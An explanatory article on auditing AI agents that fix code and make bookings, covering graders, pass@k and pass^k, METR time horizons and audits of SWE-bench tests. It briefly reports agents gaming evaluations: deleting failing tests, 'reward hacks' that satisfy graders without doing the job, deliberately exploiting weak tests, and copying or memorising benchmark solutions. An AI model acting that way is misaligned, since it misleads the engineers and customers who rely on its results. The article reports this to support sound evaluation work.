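# Auditing AI agents that write code and make bookings before trusting them to act

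## What is being audited when an AI agent writes code or makes a booking?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a browser or an airline's booking system. Companies now let agents repair production software, buy tickets and alter reservations. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts directly, so its mistake may be a faulty change to a live website or an unwanted ticket. Auditing an agent means measuring how often it goes wrong, and how much harm its mistakes do, before giving it permission to act.

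A language model on its own can only write text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, tools and memory, runs the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A company that swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool therefore has a different agent, and its old measurements may no longer hold.

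### An agent fixes a bug

The coding example builds on an illustrative task in Anthropic's guide. A website lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent starts with the bug report, a copy of the website's code and a terminal. It opens the files that handle logins and finds a line that skips the password check when the field is empty. It rewrites the line and runs the project's tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and check its outputs against the correct ones. Suppose one test now fails because the new line also locks out people who sign in through another company's account and have no password. The agent reads the error message, narrows its change and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent submits the change to the engineers with a short note on what it did.

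A task is a job together with its defined correct result. A trial is one attempt at a task. A model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may take another route on its next trial, or fail where it succeeded before. The transcript is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one trial, including any failed tests and later edits.

The grader is whatever decides whether the trial succeeded. Anthropic's guide sketches several graders used together for this task. One test tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password, and the site must reject both. Other programs inspect the code for errors without running it, another checks that the security log recorded the blocked attempt, and a second language model scores the code's quality against written criteria. In practice, according to the guide, developers mostly rely on tests for correctness and a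 model for quality.

So far the agent has changed only its own copy of the code, which can be thrown away without losing anything that matters. Once the new version goes live, real customers log in through it. Putting it into service is a consequential action, meaning a step that changes something outside the conversation and can't be undone without losing money, time or data.

### An agent moves a passenger to another flight

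The booking example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which uses a simulated airline to test agents on customer service. A customer has a ticket to Los Angeles but wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the ticket can't be changed, the customer wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one.

The agent has the airline's policy document and tools for reading and changing the booking database. It looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought 21 hours ago. The airline doesn't let anyone change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but a customer may cancel any ticket within 24 hours of buying it, so this customer has three hours left to cancel.

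The agent searches for seats to San Francisco and explains that it cannot change the ticket but can cancel it and book another. It lists the details and the price and waits for an explicit yes, which the policy requires before any database update. After the customer agrees, the agent cancels the old reservation, makes the new one and confirms both.

The terms from the bug-fix example apply here too. The task is this request together with the one correct final state of the database, a trial is one conversation, and the transcript contains both the messages and the tool calls. The grader is a program that compares the actual final state of the database with the correct one. Searching for flights is harmless, but cancelling and booking are consequential. The order of these actions also matters, because an agent that cancels before looking for seats may leave the customer with no flight and a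 wait of five to seven business days for the refund.

The error rate is the share of trials, on a stated mix of tasks, that end in a wrong result. A result can be right even if the agent doesn't complete the request. For example, if a passenger asks to cancel a trip after flying one leg, the airline's rules require the agent to hand the case to a human. An agent that cancels the remaining legs has made an error, even if the customer is pleased.

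### Why the two are checked differently

Auditors can test code by running it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used collection of real bugs from open-source projects. As Anthropic describes it, a change passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. The tests may have flaws, but they give quick, reproducible results. Engineers also keep earlier versions of their code and can usually restore one within minutes, but this repairs only the code. If an intruder copied customer records through the open login on Tuesday, the intruder will still have them after engineers restore the old version on Wednesday.

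A booking leaves a definite record. By Anthropic's account, an agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The booking must also match the request exactly. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), an article accompanying a Newsweek video series presented by the consultancy Cognizant, quotes Andrew Jordan, technology chief of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies. Jordan said that an agent asked for New York "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close".

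It is harder to tell whether an exact record is also the right one, because that depends partly on what the customer wanted. In the sample conversation from Yao and colleagues, the customer learns that the ticket cannot be changed and then asks the agent just to cancel it. Booking a new ticket to San Francisco would be an error here, although it was correct in the version above, which opens with the same request. Mills gives an example from business travel, where a request to book "within company policy" does not specify whose policy applies or which restrictions come with it.

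It also depends on rules that the customer may not know and the booking software may not enforce. The tools in the simulated airline reject a payment card that is missing from the customer's profile, but they do not check whether the fare permits a change. An agent that changes the basic economy ticket directly will therefore succeed, and the resulting reservation will look normal. The agent also enters the number of bags to charge for. A basic economy passenger gets no free checked bag as a regular member, one as a silver member and two as a gold member, and each extra bag costs $50. If the agent overlooks a silver membership, the customer pays $50 too much and no error message appears. Yao and colleagues hold that customers cannot reasonably be expected to know such rules and that the burden falls on the agent.

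### Result, path, report and damage

An audit can examine the final result, how the agent reached it, what the agent reported about it, and the damage done if the result is wrong. An agent can do well on some of these and badly on others in the same trial.

The final result is the state of the code or database when the agent stops. Most published scores measure little else, which is reasonable because the final result is what the customer or engineer is left with, and a program can often check it easily.

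An agent can reach the correct result by taking steps it shouldn't have. Suppose that the airline's agent cancels and rebooks without waiting for the customer's yes, and that the customer would have agreed. The database ends up as it should, so the trial passes. Yao and colleagues concede that passing their grader may be necessary for success but not sufficient. Similarly, a coding agent can get the tests to pass by deleting the one that failed. In both cases, only the transcript shows what went wrong. Transcripts can also show that a failure wasn't the agent's fault. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, increasingly reads them alongside its pass rates, because a bug in the test set-up sometimes stops an agent from solving a task that it could otherwise have solved. Auditing the steps has a risk too, since a grader that requires one fixed sequence will fail agents that found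 another good one. The simulated airline avoids this by letting the agent look things up in any order and comparing only what the agent wrote to the database.

The report is what the agent tells people about its work. An engineer who reads that all tests pass may approve a change without running them again, and a customer who reads that a refund is coming will stop asking about it. A false report can therefore keep people from making the check that might have caught the mistake. Yao and colleagues grade part of the report. In one task from their simulated shop, the customer wants to know how much money each of two options would save, and the agent fails unless its messages contain both amounts, even if it has processed the return correctly.

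Two agents with the same error rate can differ greatly in how much damage their errors do. A misspelt label on a web page and a login that admits strangers are both errors, but the faulty login is far more harmful. The damage also depends on how soon someone notices the error. Suppose the agent books a basic economy ticket for the wrong day. Under the simulated airline's rules, a customer who spots the mistake the same evening can cancel and get the money back, losing only a few minutes. Two days later, the customer can cancel only with travel insurance and a reason it covers, such as illness or bad weather. The insurance doesn't cover a wrong date, so the customer loses the whole fare.

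### What an audit adds to a demonstration

By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, that it predicts an agent will complete with a given probability, such as 50%. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it introduced much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding.

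A 50% success rate can be used to measure an agent's ability, but an agent that fails half the time is too unreliable to trust with bookings. METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the figure. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check.

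Figures from daily use are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the institute's own work, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Agents can clearly do a great deal, so a buyer needs to know how often and how badly they fail at the particular work the buyer wants done.

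A demonstration cannot establish that an agent is reliable. It usually consists of one task, chosen by someone who wants to impress the audience, and the audience judges success by eye. An agent that fails three times in ten will still usually get through a single demonstration.

An audit starts by choosing the mix of tasks to test. Imagine a booking agent that errs in 2% of simple cancellations and 20% of changes to whole-family bookings. If nine in ten requests are cancellations and the rest are family changes, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If half are cancellations, the rate is 11%, though the agent is the same. An error rate therefore means very little unless the reader knows the mix of tasks, and that mix should resemble the requests the agent will receive in use.

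The auditor then runs each task several times, which also lets them estimate pass^k, the probability that all k trials at the same task succeed. METR runs every task six times, or about a thousand runs for one agent. The grader has to be independent of the agent, so that the agent's own report never determines whether it passed. Even an automatic grader needs checking, so METR searches its runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the job, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding the final score.

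Finally, an auditor states how uncertain the result is. An agent that errs once in twenty attempts on average will still complete twenty trials without a mistake more than a third of the time. The auditor should therefore report both the errors observed and the highest error rate that the trials have not ruled out.

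## Why can an agent that works in a demonstration fail when the task is repeated?

Researchers have several measures of how dependably an agent repeats a success, and these can make the same agent look excellent or poor.

The simplest measure is pass@1, the probability that a single trial succeeds. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. All three are averaged over tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, the source of the airline example.

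The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. pass@k suits a coding agent that can make several attempts, run the tests on each and discard the bad ones, as long as the tests catch them. It doesn't suit a booking agent, because an agent that buys two wrong tickets before the right one would count as a success under pass@3, even though the customer has paid for all three.

### Estimating the measures from repeated trials

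To estimate these probabilities, an auditor runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass@1 is c/n, averaged over tasks. For the other two, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard formulas, in which C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

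The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeds, while the formula for pass@k gives the share with at least one success. The auditor calculates the value for each task and then averages the results.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials. Of the 45 ways to choose 8 trials from the 10, only one includes no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2%. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate, 0.8, to the eighth power misleadingly gives about 17%.

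The two results differ because the shortcut treats 80% as the agent's exact success rate, when it is an estimate from ten trials. Suppose the true rate is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 17%, and the auditor repeats the batch of ten trials many times. About 30% of the batches will contain 8 successes, 27% will contain 9, 11% will contain 10, and the rest will contain 7 or fewer. The counting formula gives 2%, 20%, 100% and 0% in these cases, and their weighted average is the true 17%, so the formula is unbiased. The shortcut is biased upward, averaging 29%, because a lucky batch raises the eighth power by more than an unlucky one lowers it.

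An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one batch. With ten trials and k = 8, the formula can return only 0%, 2%, 20% or 100% for a task, so n should be well above k. With 100 trials, an agent that succeeds 80 times gets an estimate of 16%, close to what the shortcut gives. Averaging over hundreds of tasks also reduces the effect of these jumps, so a large benchmark can use fewer trials per task than an audit of one particular request. Putting an upper bound on the error rate is a separate calculation, with its own requirements for the number of trials.

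### Two agents with the same score

Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%. A test with one trial per task would give both a score of about 80%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| Chance of serving eight different customers correctly, with tasks drawn at random | 17% | 17% |

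In the last row, both agents have the same chance of satisfying all eight customers, 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Each customer has an 80% chance of good service from Agent A whatever the request, and an 80% chance of wanting something that Agent B can do. The row above differs because pass^k describes one task repeated k times. An airline would be badly wrong to read Agent B's 80% as the chance of getting through eight successive customers without a mistake.

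Some work does involve repeating the same task. A coding agent may have to update a project's software libraries every night, or a storm may cancel a flight and leave eight passengers asking for the same rebooking. Agent B would get all eight rebookings right or all eight wrong.

The two agents also need different remedies. Agent B fails on the same tasks every time, so its operator can identify those tasks and send them to people. Agent A may fail on any task. Retrying helps Agent A if a test can pick out the successful attempt, but it does not help Agent B.

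Either agent can give a flawless demonstration. Agent B will succeed in every rehearsal if the presenter chooses a task from the good 80%. With Agent A, the presenter can record several attempts and show the best one. The audience has then watched an example of pass@k and will probably take it for pass@1.

Real agents fall between the two. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the 50% time horizon of its GPT-5 agent. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so for much of the work the outcome depends on which task the agent gets rather than on chance.

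### Why two trials of the same task differ

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same output.

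In practice, two trials of the same task often produce different results. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Usually the difference has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. The model reads its own earlier text before writing more, so from that point the two trials have different inputs. The agent's tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

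Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this matters for coding agents. They tested three openly available models with two scaffolds, each at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran each of these twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in all. The gap between a set-up's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

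Temperature 0 never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. It could also lower an agent's score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0 with the simpler scaffold. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperature settings.

With DeepSWE-preview at its normal temperature, the first difference between two trials typically came at the fifth token. At temperature 0 it came at about the 56th, still early in transcripts thousands of tokens long. In one pair of trials at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model set out to search for a particular piece of code in one trial and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first trial, it looked only in the file where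 it assumed the code would be, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and made the correct change. This pair shows how a change of wording can decide the outcome, though not how often that happens.

With the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It therefore solves more than half the tasks if the user can pick the best of five attempts, but fewer than one in six if all five must work. If every task had been equally hard for it, as for Agent A, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because the agent nearly always solved many of the tasks and hardly ever solved many others. On the rest, more than a third of the total, five attempts would typically include both successes and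 failures.

These results make small differences between published scores hard to interpret. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a true improvement of two points, and about 36 to detect one point. A buyer who chooses an agent because it scored two points higher in a single run may be relying on a chance difference. The models in the study are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the better models in the study were more consistent. Even so, Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks at the first attempt with the simpler scaffold, lost more than a fifth of its score when it had to succeed five times in a row, falling to 49.1% (its pass^5 score).

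### Unclear requests and changing screens

Booking agents often work through websites made for people, so the nearest evidence comes from agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran such agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, solving 70.2% on a single attempt and 61.2% every time in three attempts.

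The researchers then removed possible causes of the variation one at a time, starting with randomness in the model. They set the temperature to 0 and used server software that keeps other people's requests from affecting the model's arithmetic. Of three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less so. All three were still far less likely to succeed on all three attempts at a task than on a single attempt, so randomness in choosing tokens can't have been the only cause.

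Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, even though the task stayed the same. A booking site that moves a button or changes its colours could have a similar effect, and a demonstration on the earlier version of the page would not reveal it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to such changes and consistency between runs as separate parts of reliability.

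Clearer instructions made a larger difference. Many of the original requests had more than one reasonable reading, but the grader accepted only one. When the researchers rewrote the requests to state what the grader would check, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. Part of the apparently erratic behaviour therefore came from the agent guessing differently each time what the person meant. The researchers used the grader's code to rewrite the requests, which a customer could not do. But a customer does know which date and airport they want, so an agent can get the same benefit by asking before it books.

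Feedback after a failure helped even more. When a simulated user told the GPT-5 agent what was wrong and let it try again, up to five times, its pass^3 rose to 63.2%. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the figure was 55.7%, slightly worse than a single attempt with clear instructions. An agent can use this kind of feedback to correct code before anyone puts it into service, but feedback about a ticket may arrive after the airline has taken the money.

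Agents also approach the same task differently from trial to trial, and fixing the approach in advance did not reliably help. The researchers had a model write a plan from earlier attempts, noting what had worked and what had failed, and gave it to the agent for the next round. The GPT-5 agent's score rose from 57.6% to 61.8%, but the Claude agent's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%. An operator who adds a standard procedure to an agent's instructions should therefore test the agent again.

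### Longer tasks give more chances to fail

Demonstrations also tend to be short, which can make an agent look more reliable than it is on longer tasks. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result, the agent will complete about 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step ones.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested how far real agents follow this pattern. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split evenly into four groups by how long a person would need. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed trials. With the basic scaffold, average pass@1 was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of up to half an hour, 50.5% on those of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones. The study stopped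 any trial that reached 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long tasks that the agent would have finished.

Performance falls much more on long tasks in some kinds of work than in others, which the averages don't show. On a score that gives credit for each completed part of a task, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent reads quickly, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The decline seems to come more from the number of dependent steps than from the time a person would need. For a booking agent, changing a family's trip with two connections is therefore a harder test than reading one long policy document.

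Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. Assuming that their long tasks have four times as many steps as the short ones, they predict a success rate of 33% on the long tasks for the model Qwen3 30B, which achieved 22.2%. But DeepSeek V3, one of their strongest models, did better than the same calculation predicts, achieving 84.8% rather than about 74%. They attribute the faster fall to agents tending to stick with a mistake once they have made it. That can't fully explain it, because for a given error rate per step, more trials are free of mistakes when the mistakes cluster in a few of them. The long tasks may have had more steps than the calculation assumes, or harder ones.

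Performance on short tasks was also a poor guide to choosing a model for long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar success rates on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen succeeded 34.3% of the time and Llama 54.5%. The second scaffold, which let the agent keep notes for itself, helped none of the ten models on the longer tasks and made six of them worse.

In a simpler experiment in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), agents followed a hidden chain of links, each visible only after the agent had inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with sixteen. The task is artificial and the models are old, so the numbers don't carry over to current agents. But they do show that an agent with a perfect record on short tasks can start to fail on tasks only a few steps longer.

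### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizons put this decline on a single scale. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time a human expert needs for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The 50% figures have grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgment tasks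 in METR's update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon only about 1 hour 10 minutes. An agent expected to complete half of all 12-hour tasks would therefore still fail one in five tasks of little more than an hour.

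The 80% figure also depends heavily on the choice of curve. When METR refitted the data for recent models with other reasonable curves, the 80% horizon rose by up to 100% and the 50% horizon fell by up to 35%. The difference comes from a handful of failures on very easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost no such failures, so fitting them makes it flatter, which puts the 80% horizon at a shorter task length and the 50% horizon at a longer one. To check this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

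The human times on the other axis are also uncertain. METR estimates that a single expert's time is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

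These problems get worse at the success rates that bookings require. METR publishes no time horizon for 99% success. Extending the standard curve for Opus 4.6 to that level gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, which no one should take literally. A company that needs 99% success on half-hour booking changes cannot tell from a time horizon whether an agent will achieve it, and has to count the agent's failures on those changes directly.

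## How can one tell whether an agent's code is correct?

Most published scores for coding agents depend on hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works for SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified. Each task pairs a bug report from an open-source project with the developers' own fix, known as the reference fix. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's change. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken the features those tests cover. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

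The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, not every other fix that someone might write, so the grader can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a wrong result (a false pass), which makes an agent's measured error rate too low, or reject a right one (a false fail), which makes the rate too high. An auditor who knows how common each mistake is can correct for both.

### How wrong code passes

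In one SWE-bench task, Django, a website toolkit, hands a database password to another program that accepts only text. The reference fix therefore converts the password to text first. The hidden test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 submitted changes that pass without the conversion, though each would fail on a password stored as a number.

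In that case the test runs the faulty line, but with an input that doesn't expose the fault. Other tests never reach the code that matters. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example in which Django's developers changed the function that the toolkit uses to make text safe to display on a web page. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, relies on the first and needed a matching change. The tests check only the first function, so an agent can ignore the second and still pass. Some agents exploit such gaps deliberately, but careless agents benefit from them too.

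To estimate how common false passes are, Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes for SWE-bench Verified, and then write tests to catch them. They ran these stronger tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents of the time. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers also had to correct the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because the first version required details specific to the reference fix.

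A similar audit of a newer model gave a larger figure. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the same tasks. Language models acting as auditors then looked for inputs on which the agent's change failed and the reference fix did not. After the audit, 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved, so the auditors had overturned nearly a third of the passes. Some of the rejected changes may have been acceptable, because two good fixes can behave differently in cases that the bug report doesn't mention. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes an earlier audit in which people inspected 77 changes that behaved differently from the reference fix. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

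### How right code fails

False fails often occur because tests rely on specific names. In one task, based on a bug report for pylint, a Python code checker, the agent must make diagrams show declared types. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

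A test may also check work that the agent wasn't asked to do. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in one change. The SWE-bench task based on that change describes only one of the faults, but its tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched for such hidden requirements in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer projects. In 25 of its 98 graded stages, a test depended on a name or file location the agent could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the agents' ranking. Buyers may therefore still be able to use the benchmark to compare agents, but an error rate taken from it could be far off.

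Tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) graded the same changes by Claude Opus 5.5 before and after its developers repaired the benchmark's tests. In one task, three changes that fulfilled the request failed the original tests but passed the repaired ones. In another, one change passed the original tests but failed once they covered behaviour that the task explicitly required.

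### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 the company reported that many of those were faulty too. It had selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers had reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description, as in the SymPy case, and 5.1% had other problems.

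The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. Choosing tasks this way is also much better for finding false fails than false passes.

The audit also found signs that models had memorised answers. The bugs and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the version of Django that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than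 its ID number. Memorisation helps most where the tests are too strict, because a model that has memorised the hidden name passes tests that reject equally good fixes using another name.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

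An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

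OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

Low coverage produces false passes, and the other three flaws mostly produce false fails. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents chose it in only 4.1%, so an automated audit may miss many false passes.

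OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of every task, which found 15–24% of them unsolvable as written. That figure excludes tasks that are broken because their tests are too easy to pass.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed or remembered the names that strict tests required, or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version history. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish audit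 results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

### Would the project accept the change?

Even a good test suite leaves out much of what maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, want from a change. They also care whether other people will be able to read and extend the code. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes and, for comparison, 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell the reviewers who or what had written each change.

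The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers disagree and divided every model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so it could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

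Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are false passes, if the maintainer was right. Poor-quality code may still work but take longer to change later, so the 24-point gap, which includes these rejections, is not an error rate. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

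METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and because the bugs were old, they might have recognised the real fixes. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, well behind the agents of late 2026. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, after a small check found a valid change in only one of 27 such tasks. OpenAI's first audit suggests that valid changes fail the tests more often than that, at least on the harder tasks. If so, the true gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions is smaller.

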